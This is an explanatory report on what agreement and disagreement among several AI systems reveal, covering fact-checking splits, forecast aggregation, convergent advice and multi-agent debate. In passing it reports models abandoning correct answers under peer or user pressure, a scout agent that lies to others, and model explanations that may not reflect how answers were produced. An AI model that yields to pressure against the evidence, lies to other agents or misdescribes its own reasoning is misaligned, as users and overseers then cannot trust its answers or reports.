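They also repeated a study that had found Russian state television was more likely to credit Russian officials for good economic news than to blame them for bad. Some models' labels reproduced this finding, but those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B produced the opposite result. This second case is less clearly a false disagreement, because deciding whether a news report implicitly credits an official takes some interpretation.

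A simulation by Yang and Wang shows that accuracy alone does not protect researchers from this problem. Three imaginary annotators read patient records to determine whether a new drug causes more side effects than an older one. The true effect is 1.0. One annotator is right 85% of the time and makes random errors, and the resulting estimate is 0.62. The other two are right about 94% of the time, but one mostly overlooks side effects in patients who took the new drug, and the other in patients who took the older one. Their labels produce estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. A researcher who compared the labels would see that the annotators disagree most about particular groups of patients, which the accuracy figures do not show.

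### How to recognize the causes

If the labels are vague, systems give different verdicts but the same reasons. A program that compares answers word for word can create a similar, purely technical disagreement. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark with the correct answer "$5" that marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. A program that counted votes this way would treat those three answers as a three-way split, even though the systems all agreed.

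AI systems can disagree about a settled fact when the question is ambiguous, because they may interpret it differently. One claim in Lenz's August study was that the US Senate had "approved a resolution halting" American forces from hostilities against Iran. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini rated it True, GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonar rated it Mostly False, and Grok rated it False. The claim could mean that the Senate had voted for a resolution calling for a halt, or that the resolution had actually stopped the fighting. Some systems may also have found reports from before a vote, and others reports from after it.

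Differences in search results show up in the sources the systems cite, especially in the sources' dates. After Full Fact published fact checks debunking some AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used those fact checks and correctly said that the images weren't real. Two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

One claim appears in both the May and August versions of Lenz's study, although Lenz describes the August claims as entirely new. The claim is that the downloadable dataset for a 2024 index of gender equality includes a field called "required annual change". In May, the three systems without search answered True or Mostly True, and the two with search answered False. In August, when all the systems could search, the verdicts still ranged from False to True. The systems disagreed even though the answer was not in doubt, since anyone could check it by opening the file.

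Chance variation is easy to overlook because most people ask each system only once. Lenz also asked only once, so its figures mix chance variation with lasting differences between the systems. Even the best models are not fully consistent on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

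The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so errors should be rarer on ordinary easy questions in text. Even so, if five systems are each right 97% of the time and err independently, at least one will be wrong on 14% of questions.

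Refusals and technical failures can look like disagreement. In Lenz's August test, Claude Fable 5 returned no usable output for 145 of the 1,000 claims. According to Lenz, such failures could be refusals by a safety filter, timeouts or exceeded usage limits. Lenz asked Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so about one in seven of the verdicts listed under Fable 5 came from another model. Neither model returned a usable verdict on where marsupial mice live in Australia, though the answer is not seriously disputed. If four systems give the same answer and the fifth gives none, the result is four matching votes and one missing vote, not a 4-1 split.

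A weaker system often disagrees with the others, and on different questions. In August, Sonar Deep Research disagreed most often. When at least three of the other four systems agreed, it matched them 63% of the time, compared with 78% to 86% for the others. It may have been stricter about caveats rather than less accurate, since it also called fewer claims True than any other system did. A user can tell a weak system from a strict one by testing it on questions with known answers. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency scores as low as 18.6%. A panel that included a model that scored that low would often split on elementary questions, however good its other members were.

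### Sorting a split

A user can often find the cause of a disagreement by changing one thing at a time. The user can first ask each system the same question again, then define the terms, specify the date, give every system the same sources, and finally ask each system which fact would change its answer. Repeating the question comes first because a user who doesn't know how much the answers vary by chance can't tell whether a later step made any difference.

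One of the widest splits in Lenz's August study was over the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world." Gemini 3.1 Pro answered True, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 answered Mostly True, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonar Deep Research answered False. Lenz did not apply the five steps to these verdicts, so the responses below are hypothetical.

The user starts by asking each system the same question five times, in a new conversation each time. If GPT-5.6-Sol always answers False, it has a stable position. If it answers False three times and Mostly True twice, it is closer to undecided, and the original vote exaggerated the split. Five repeats can miss instability. A system that departs from its usual verdict 30% of the time still has a 17% chance of giving five matching answers.

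Next, the user defines "illegal". It could mean that no country's law allows one person to own another, or that every country punishes enslavement as a crime. Mauritania, for example, abolished slavery in 1981 but did not make it a crime until 2007. In 2020, the legal scholars Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain reported that almost half of the world's countries had no criminal law against slavery. The claim is roughly true in the first sense and was false in the second, at least in 2020. The systems that answered True and False may have been answering different questions. The user can ask each question separately and request a yes or no with any exceptions listed, which also avoids the vague label "Mostly True".

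Suppose the systems now agree that some countries have not made enslavement a crime, but still disagree about whether any country allows ownership of a person. The user asks about the laws in force on December 1, 2026. A date in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a system has found current law, so the user also asks when each source was last updated.

The user then gives all five systems the same documents, such as the relevant constitutions and statutes. Letting each system search for itself may not be enough. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that web search improved models' verdicts on PolitiFact claims only moderately, even though the fact checks were available online. If a system changes its answer after reading a law it had not found before, it probably disagreed because it lacked that source.

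Finally, the user asks each side which fact would change its answer. For the systems that say slavery is illegal everywhere, it might be one country whose law permits it. The others might cite the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime". Both sides can agree on the amendment's wording and still disagree about whether the exception makes slavery legal. The remaining disagreement is about legal interpretation. Another web search is unlikely to settle it, but a constitutional lawyer could explain how courts have read the exception.

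If both systems name the same fact that would settle the dispute, the user can check it. If they name unrelated facts, they are probably still reading the question differently, and the user should go back to the definitions. If neither can name a fact that would matter, they may be disagreeing about values. But a system's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, and some systems abandon a correct answer when a user questions it, so the user should check the facts the systems name and not just see which one gives way.

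If the systems still disagree after all five steps, the cause is probably not chance, wording, dates or missing documents. The evidence may be inconclusive, or one side may be misreading a document that settles the question. If they still disagree about whether two drugs interact dangerously, the nurse would have reason to show the disputed passage to a pharmacist, but the disagreement would not prove that medical experts disagree.

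### When the same sources create a false consensus

Giving every system the same sources can remove a false disagreement, but it can also create a false consensus. If the documents are wrong or leave out something important, all five systems may repeat the mistake. Suppose the user had supplied only the 2020 survey of slavery laws, and a country had passed a new law since then. The one system that had found the new law by itself might drop its correct answer to match the survey, turning a 4-1 split into a unanimous error.

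Lenz's study faced a similar risk. Lenz could not block its site for Gemini, and the site appeared among the systems' sources in 39 of 5,000 runs. Ten of those runs cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim in question. Systems that copied such a page would have agreed with one another without checking anything, but these citations were too rare to affect the overall results much.

A user can limit the risk by recording the systems' answers and sources before giving them any documents. The documents should include the best sources that each side found, not just those that support the majority. If the systems then all agree, that is still only one line of evidence, because they all read the same documents.

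## What does the pattern mean for forecasts and for questions on which people disagree?

AI systems can agree on a forecast while the outcome is still very uncertain, and they may agree on a matter of taste or values because they have learned the same answer. Nobody can check either kind of answer when the systems give it. People can eventually judge a forecast by what happens, but they cannot settle a question of values that way.

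### Close forecasts of an open event

Suppose three AI systems put the chance that a regulator will approve a new drug by June at 60%, 61% and 62%. They agree almost perfectly, but what they agree on is that approval is far from certain. If *p̄* is the average forecast, a simple measure of the uncertainty is *p̄*(1−*p̄*), which is 0 for a certain event and 0.25 for a coin toss. It splits exactly into two parts:

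$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{average of } (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The average of *p*ᵢ(1−*p*ᵢ) is the uncertainty that the individual forecasts express, and the average of (*p*ᵢ−*p̄*)² is the disagreement between them.

| Forecasts | Total uncertainty | Expressed by the forecasts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 61%, 62% | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.0001 |
| 30%, 61%, 92% | 0.238 | 0.174 | 0.064 |
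| 97%, 98%, 99% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |

The forecasts around 61% are exactly as close together as those around 98%, but the event they predict is twelve times as uncertain by this measure. A user who sees only the spread would miss the difference.

Economists have long debated whether disagreement among human forecasters is a good measure of uncertainty. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same kind of split to a survey in which each forecaster gives probabilities for a range of outcomes. When inflation was at its target, the forecasters' own uncertainty made up nine tenths of the total. When inflation was below the target, their forecasts diverged while each forecaster remained as confident as before. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) likewise separates shocks that all forecasters face from differences in what they know.

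Agreement can even grow as knowledge gets worse. In the theoretical model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), forecasters whose information is equally out of date all predict the long-run average, so their forecasts converge while their uncertainty rises. Similarly, AI systems that cannot search the web might agree on the usual rate of an event when asked about one that falls long after their training data end, because none of them has recent information.

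A wide spread of forecasts may show only that the event is hard to predict, so it is not a clear warning either. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested this on 928 three-month forecasts for shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets, made by seven AI advisors that all ran on Google's Gemini with different instructions. The error of their average forecast was about 10 percentage points where the advisors agreed most and about 21 where they agreed least. Simply assuming that no price would change produced almost the same increase in error, from about 10 points to about 21, because the advisors had disagreed about volatile assets, whose prices are hard for anyone to predict.

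Some of the similarity is inevitable, because half of the average forecasts were for changes of about 3% or less, and such forecasts must have nearly the same errors as predicting no change. Still, the advisors did no better overall than the no-change rule. Errors were smaller for the quarter of assets whose prices had moved least in the past (8 points) than for the quarter on which the advisors agreed most (10 points), though the difference almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four forecasting rounds. Ramdowar works for the company that runs the advisors, which makes this unflattering result more credible, but the result may not hold for a panel of different models.

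Agreement about direction was no more reliable. When at least six of the seven advisors expected a price to move the same way, their average forecast had the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. This advantage disappeared when Ramdowar scored the advisors' most common direction instead of their average forecast. The most common direction was right 54% of the time even when fewer than six advisors agreed.

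### Do AI forecasters make the same errors?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are in effect a single oracle, because they tend to make similar errors when they forecast. The paper tested the three models on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

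This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the same outcome goes into both models' errors. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random between 0% and 100% for events that happen half the time. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. For two unrelated forecasters who are well calibrated and about as accurate as these models, the correlation would be roughly 0.7. Most of the 0.77 could therefore come from how the paper defines an error. The human figures come from research published in 2014, and the paper did not measure how closely people's errors matched on the same 568 questions. The claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's has little support.

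A shared lean toward "yes" is better evidence of a common error. On average, Claude's forecasts were 7 points too high, GPT-4o's 12 and Gemini's 14. Averaging the three would still leave a forecast about 11 points too high, and a user who saw them agree would have no sign of the error.

The models may also share errors with people. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, their forecasts tended to be too high on the same topics as human forecasters', especially technology, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. The match disappeared on later questions, and five topics are too few to support a firm conclusion. But if models learn people's biases from what people write, an AI panel that agrees with a human crowd is not an independent check on it.

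Comparing the forecasts themselves avoids the problem with the errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, after giving each model the same kind of research to read. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts very similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more, though they were about as accurate. So some leading models from different companies forecast alike, but good forecasters who have read the same evidence should also make fairly similar forecasts.

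### Combining AI forecasts

If *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the squared error of the average forecast is

$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \text{average of } (p_i-y)^2 - \text{average of } (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

Disagreement therefore determines how much an average improves on its typical member. Suppose one panel forecasts 60%, 61% and 62%, and another forecasts 30%, 61% and 92%. Both average 61%, so if the regulator approves the drug, both averages have a squared error of 0.152, and you can't tell from the spread how good the average is. In the widely spread panel, the members' squared errors average 0.216, so averaging helps a good deal, while in the other panel it gains almost nothing.

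This explains the main result of Aitchison and colleagues. They tried every allowed way of drawing five forecasts from their five models, and the best mix used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were largely interchangeable. These differences are small given that there were only 113 questions, and the researchers, who work for a forecasting company, treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact numbers.

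*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) made the idea of an AI crowd well known. Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions and found it statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of 925 people. However, a test with so few questions can easily miss a real difference.

Later research suggests that AI crowds without web access were still less accurate than a prediction market. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Many of the events had happened before some models' training ended, so those models could have known the answers. The large commercial models appeared to be 36% better than the small downloadable ones, but only 9% better on questions that no model could have answered from training data. The models were substantially less accurate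 than the market, even when compared with its forecast at the time each model's training ended. These results may not apply to models that can search the web.

Whether combining models helps depends on which models are used and how they are weighted. Douven found that a combination using weights learned from earlier questions beat every individual model and every simple average. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used learned weights to combine pairs of models drawn from 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 groups, a pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, so a user would still have to find the right one in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help.

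Simple averaging worked well in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), where averaging ten forecasts did much better than using one, with little gain beyond the first few. Averaging tends to make predictions worse when one forecaster is far better than the rest, as in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament in predicting which new ventures would succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and combining all 20 models, or just the top three, gave a worse ranking than Gemini's alone. The only reported improvement came from pairing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini (0.77), and it was small enough to be due to chance.

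### Do panels split where people split?

On some questions, informed people disagree and no later event will show who was right. For example, which of two essays is better written depends partly on the reader. A panel would be especially useful on such questions if its members disagreed where people do, because users could then see from the votes that a question is contested.

AI systems may agree on a question that divides readers. Suppose 60% of readers prefer essay A and 40% prefer essay B. If five AI systems each name the essay that most readers would prefer, and all judge correctly, the vote is 5-0 for A, which does not show that 40% of readers prefer B. Asking each system how it expects readers to divide would at least allow it to answer "60 to 40".

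Kohli's nine judges followed human disagreement only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied matters of taste. They took AI answers to 50 open-ended requests and had 25 people rate each answer from 1 to 5. Another 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of answers. They then scored the same material with 56 language models, four AI judges and six reward models, which developers use to predict what people will like. The models' scores followed the average human rating much less closely on answers that divided the human raters. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current systems treat quality as having a single standard and handle differences in taste badly.

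Some of this drop could be a statistical effect. When people disagree about an answer, its average rating tends to fall near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation for any model to predict. The comparison is also between each model and the average person, so it does not show whether the AI judges disagreed with one another about the answers that divided people, which a user of a panel needs to know.

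Disagreement among experts matters more in fields such as medicine and law, where it is important to know that the profession is divided. The AI judges agreed on a Thai bar exam answer that divided the examiners, which is a warning, but it is only one answer. A proper test would compare how divided the AI panel and specialists are on each of many questions where the specialists' views are on record. It would also need a second group of specialists, because if one group of doctors can barely predict where another will split, there is little reason to expect an AI panel to do it well.

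### The same advice from every model

AI systems also give similar answers when a request has many good answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 such requests, 50 times each. Answers from different models to the same request were 71% to 82% similar on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe an iPhone case.

Much of the measured similarity between answers comes from their responding to the same request, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* still finds convergence after allowing for that. Pairs of answers in the original data were two to three times as likely to be very similar (above 80%) as pairs expressing different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. In the reanalysis, which covered 43 of the original models,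 90% of the answers used a river and only 3% used weaving, so the original description was wrong and understated how uniform the models were.

A comparison with people is missing. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large group of people might choose that metaphor nearly as often as AI systems do. The reanalysis describes an attempt to collect human answers online, but most of the submissions were suspected to have come from AI.

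Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes one of two informal tests of everyday advice from late 2026. A website asked 12 mostly small, cheap models for their top three answers to questions such as which book to read or what to do in a city. Each model got a score from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match) for how well its list matched the consensus of the other eleven. The scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.59 for DeepSeek, so the models' answers overlapped but were far from unanimous. The test used a few hundred questions, many of them from the site owner.

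The other test, described in *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026), found much stronger convergence. Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. The models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked which book would change the user's life, and computer science 90% of the time when asked what to study. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second choice. The answers did change when he gave the models specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with. This is one person's experiment, though an independent recount of his data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

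When five systems recommend the same book, their agreement shows that it is a popular recommendation, but hardly anything about whether this reader will like it. Agreement can also reflect sound advice. When Collier asked where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named an investment recommended an index fund, which spreads money across a whole market. Gupta (2026) writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* that finance professors have been trying to persuade the public to do this for decades. This agreement is defensible because research supports it, and a user could find that research without counting answers.

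### Values and politics

Whether people should be allowed to sell a kidney depends partly on facts, such as whether payment would increase the supply of kidneys and how donors fare afterwards. A panel's agreement on those points deserves the same weight as its agreement on any other factual question. The rest is about values, for instance whether a poor person's consent to the sale is free enough to count.

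If five systems all reply that thoughtful people disagree and then list arguments on both sides, they may be following similar instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models, in published guidelines, to be even-handed on contested political questions. Such agreement reflects a policy about how to answer and doesn't show that the arguments are equally strong. Developers can check by asking their models the same question before and after the training that shapes their behavior. If the models agree only afterwards, that training is the likely cause.

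Differences in law may explain why models from different countries disagree. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Culture may also matter, through the languages a model learned from and the people who rated its answers. If models disagree on a subject that Chinese chatbots avoided in Lin and Blachez's audit, the split could reflect what each developer is allowed to say rather than what the evidence shows. Users still need evidence to settle a factual question, because a legal restriction on one side does not prove the other side right.

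A model's country of origin is only a rough guide to how it will answer. In the Magic Numbers test, the five Chinese models matched the consensus more closely (0.47 on average) than the six American ones (0.38), but Alibaba's Qwen scored the same as the American average. The five Chinese models helped form the consensus used to score them, and the questions were about everyday tastes, not politics. Models from the same company can also disagree about values, as OpenAI's did in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*.

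Agreement between AI systems on values might be evidence of moral truth, if some moral claims are true and the systems have absorbed centuries of human argument about them. The agreement would be more convincing if the systems came from countries with different laws and political cultures, because a shared policy would then be a less likely explanation. Someone who finds every system opposed to their view may also have overlooked an argument, which they can read and judge for themselves.

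The case against starts from the odds formula, which requires knowing how often the systems are right. A hospital can measure this for drug interactions by using questions with known answers. But people who disagree about the morality of selling kidneys would not accept the same answer key, so nobody can say whether a 5-0 vote should raise the odds, lower them or leave them unchanged. A system that developers have trained to give an approved answer will also give it whether or not it is right. In Goldman's terms, such a system is a non-discriminating reflector, so its vote adds no evidence.

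The case against relying on agreement between AI systems is stronger when the question is what is right. Agreement between systems from different countries adds less than it seems to, because they still learned from much of the same text, and an argument is no better when five systems make it than when one does. Agreement is better evidence of which views are common in that text. But it is a poor substitute for asking people, because the text over-represents those who write a lot online, especially in English. A legislator who wants to know what citizens think about selling kidneys would learn more from a survey.

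## Should the systems answer separately or discuss the question first?

The systems should usually answer separately first and exchange evidence afterwards. A discussion can spread a good argument or a fact that only one system had found. But it removes the independence that gives agreement much of its value as evidence. A 5-0 vote after a discussion may reflect five separate judgments, or one system's judgment that the other four adopted.

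### Multi-agent debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. In one example, two copies calculated the number of gems in a treasure chest and got 225 and 595. After reading the other solution, the copy that got 225 corrected part of its working and got 560. One round later, both gave the right answer, 595.

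Three copies of a ChatGPT model from that time, debating for two rounds, got 82% on arithmetic, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a majority vote of separate answers. On school mathematics, debate scored 85% and the vote 81%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Debate also beat a single copy on facts about computer scientists (74% to 66%) and on MMLU questions (71% to 64%), but Du and colleagues don't report majority-vote results for these. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

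The copies almost always ended up agreeing. Du and colleagues call them "agreeable" and found that prompts making them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Some of the benefit of discussion may come from the chance to revise an answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had groups of ten copies of a model either debate or revise their answers individually, without seeing the others', and then vote. On hard MMLU questions, the debating groups of Qwen2.5-7B were right 60.7% of the time, and on average 90.1% of their members gave the same answer. The groups that revised individually agreed less (81.7%) but were right more often (66.7%).

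The size of the effect depended on the model. On hard mathematics problems, copies of Ministral-3-8B were right 21% of the time when they debated and 48% when they revised separately, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference on either test. All three models are small, and stronger ones may make better use of one another's reasoning. Still, a developer who wants to know whether debate helps should compare it with separate revision, which used less than half as much text in these tests.

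### When each system knows something different

Discussion should help most when each system has information that the others lack. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study this situation in people. In these tasks, the facts that everyone in the group knows favor a wrong option, while the facts that each member alone knows favor the right one.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that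 a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Groups of agents from 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, chose correctly in 30.1% of runs on 65 such tasks. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly in 80.7%. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once someone had mentioned it, but rarely tried to find out what information the others had. People also struggle with these tasks. On three of them, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%.

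Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often a majority of the group chose the better option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17% to 36% of the time. Four agents choosing at random would do so 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. All the models were Anthropic's, so the experiment doesn't show how a group of models from different companies would do.

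Discussion helped most models in the tests by Li and colleagues, where agents were right only 8% to 22% of the time before they talked, so these results don't support voting without any exchange. Discussion helped much less than giving one agent all the facts, though. The tasks also exaggerate how often a group's shared evidence is misleading, because their designers made that evidence misleading.

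Unlike in everyday questions, the facts in these tasks are true. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Anthropic notes that making agents more skeptical would protect them from liars but make them more likely to ignore a lone colleague with a decisive fact. Greater ability may help with both problems, since Mythos 5 was also the least misled by the lying scout.

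### Peer pressure among models

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer in about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Language models can conform much more often. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) selected 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with high confidence. They showed it three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer, followed by a line saying that all three agreed. The model switched to the wrong answer on 75.75% of the questions, judging by its internal activity just before it answered.

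When one of the three voices argued for the right answer instead, the figure fell to 5.25%. When that voice only said it disagreed and gave the right answer, without arguing for it, the figure still fell to about 13%.

Replacing one wrong voice with a right one made less difference under less artificial conditions. The main version of the prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", which forced the model to pick a letter at once. With that ending, the model changed its answer on 80% of questions when it saw four wrong voices, and on 13% when it saw three wrong voices and one right one. Without the ending, the figures were 68% and 36%. Results also varied widely between models. In the test with three wrong voices, Mistral-7B changed its answer on 87% of the questions it had known, Gemma-2-9B on 15% and Qwen2.5-7B on 8%.

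Dissent helped less in a broader test. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), one wrong peer caused 23 models to change an average of 11.2% of their correct MMLU answers, and four wrong peers caused them to change 22.8%. When one peer in an otherwise wrong majority answered correctly, the rate fell by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and by 16 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) suggests that a lone dissenter can sometimes increase conformity.

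Developers often blame this tendency on training with human feedback, which rewards agreeable answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested that explanation by comparing four families of models before and after such training. The versions without it gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons, so the training does not seem to be the main cause.

Changing an answer after hearing from others can be sensible. A model that was nearly guessing should give more weight to its peers than one with good evidence, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) links switching to how uncertain a model was beforehand. But Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead than to Correct*, found that a wrong consensus overturns right answers more readily than a right consensus corrects wrong ones.

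### When most of the group starts out wrong

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, July 2026) examines what happens when every member of a group can be swayed this way. The agents, mostly copies of small downloadable models, first answered multiple-choice questions alone, then revised their answers three times after seeing how many others had chosen each option. They saw only these counts and, in some runs, the average confidence, with no arguments or evidence.

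Groups that started mostly right usually stayed right, and groups that started mostly wrong rarely recovered:

| Questions | Final answer right when most agents started right | Final answer right when most started wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 71% to 100% | 0% to 32% |
| School science (ARC) | 94% to 100% | 0% to 36% |

On the hard TruthfulQA questions, 25% to 55% of the groups' answers ended as a confident, wrong consensus, depending on the run. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference, and neither did hiding the agents' confidence from each other. When a minority started with the right answer, the majority outvoted it 71% to 100% of the time across runs, though each run had only about 5 to 21 such questions.

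The tipping point was at about 37% of agents starting with the right answer, not 50%, because the wrong agents were split among several options. Above that level, the right answer usually had more supporters than any single wrong one, so a simple count of the first answers would probably have picked mostly the same answers. Exchanging votes made the groups more unanimous but gave them no new information about the question.

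One dissenter had a strong effect in the experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo, which seems to conflict with this result, but their model already had the right answer and the dissenter helped it resist pressure. In Hu's groups, the dissenters had to change the answers of agents that started out wrong, and they could offer only a vote. Hu did find that dissent protects right answers, which agents abandoned about 2.2 times as often when the others were unanimously wrong as when the others were divided.

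A developer might try to let agents correct their mistakes while blocking changes from right to wrong. In one such change, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched to the reverse after seeing that three peers had chosen it. Hu points out that blocking these changes requires knowing whether the first answer was right, which is the original problem. The best signals of a model's own correctness had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and test, and Hu's simulation suggests that about 0.96 would be needed to keep the groups from collapsing.

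### How a 3-2 split becomes 5-0

Suppose the nurse's five systems judge the claim that two drugs interact dangerously. Systems A, B and C find the 2019 product information, which mentions no interaction, and answer "false". D and E find a safety notice from 2026 and answer "true". The systems then answer again, after seeing either the vote count or the sources:

| System | First answer | After seeing only the votes | After reading all the sources |
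|---|---|---|---|
| A | False | False | True |
| B | False | False | True |
| C | False | False | True |
| D | True | False | True |
| E | True | False | True |
| **Vote** | **3-2 for false** | **5-0 for false** | **5-0 for true** |

Both discussions end in a unanimous vote, but for opposite answers. If the nurse sees only the final vote for "false", she doesn't learn that two systems disagreed or that a safety notice exists. The unanimous vote for "true" has better support, but it rests on a single notice, which she should check.

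Suppose the five systems in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time and at first err independently. They then discuss 1,000 questions, and the minority always gives in to the majority. Every final vote is 5-0, and 942 of the 1,000 are right. The odds formula would put the odds that each vote is right at 1,024 to 1, but the real odds are about 16 to 1.

The first votes were a much better guide to which answers were wrong. About 256 of them were 3-2, and these included 51 of the 58 wrong majorities. If the nurse had sent only those questions to a pharmacist, the remaining 744 answers would have contained about seven errors, but after the discussion she can no longer tell which questions to send.

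### Recording answers and exchanging evidence

In a better procedure, the user first saves each system's separate answer and sources, as should happen before any sharing of documents. The user then gives all the systems the combined evidence, without saying which system gave which answer, and has each one answer again separately. Finally, the user records which systems changed their answers and what evidence they cite for the change. The experiments support parts of this procedure but do not test it as a whole.

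Saving the first answers takes almost no extra work, because a debate normally starts with them. The final answers are a poor substitute for them. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), between 8% and 90% of agents gave in to the majority, depending on the model, and some of those agents still represented their original premise internally.

Hiding the votes removes much of the pressure to conform. When Kumarappan and Mujoo showed Llama-3.1-8B three anonymous arguments for a wrong answer, the model switched to that answer on 36% of questions. Adding a line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%. Even a single sentence stating the wrong answer, with no arguments or other models, switched it on 64%. Earlier research reviewed in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repetition can also mislead models, which is a reason to list a source only once even if four systems found it.

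Exchanging evidence is still risky, because a persuasive argument for a wrong answer can mislead a system even if it isn't told how many others support that answer. Ko, Shin and colleagues, in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found that an agent making the final decision became less accurate when its opponents wrote longer arguments. Short quotations with their sources are therefore safer to exchange than essays. The user should also ask every system to list all the relevant facts it found, including those that count against its answer, because agents in the hidden-profile tasks often didn't share a decisive fact.

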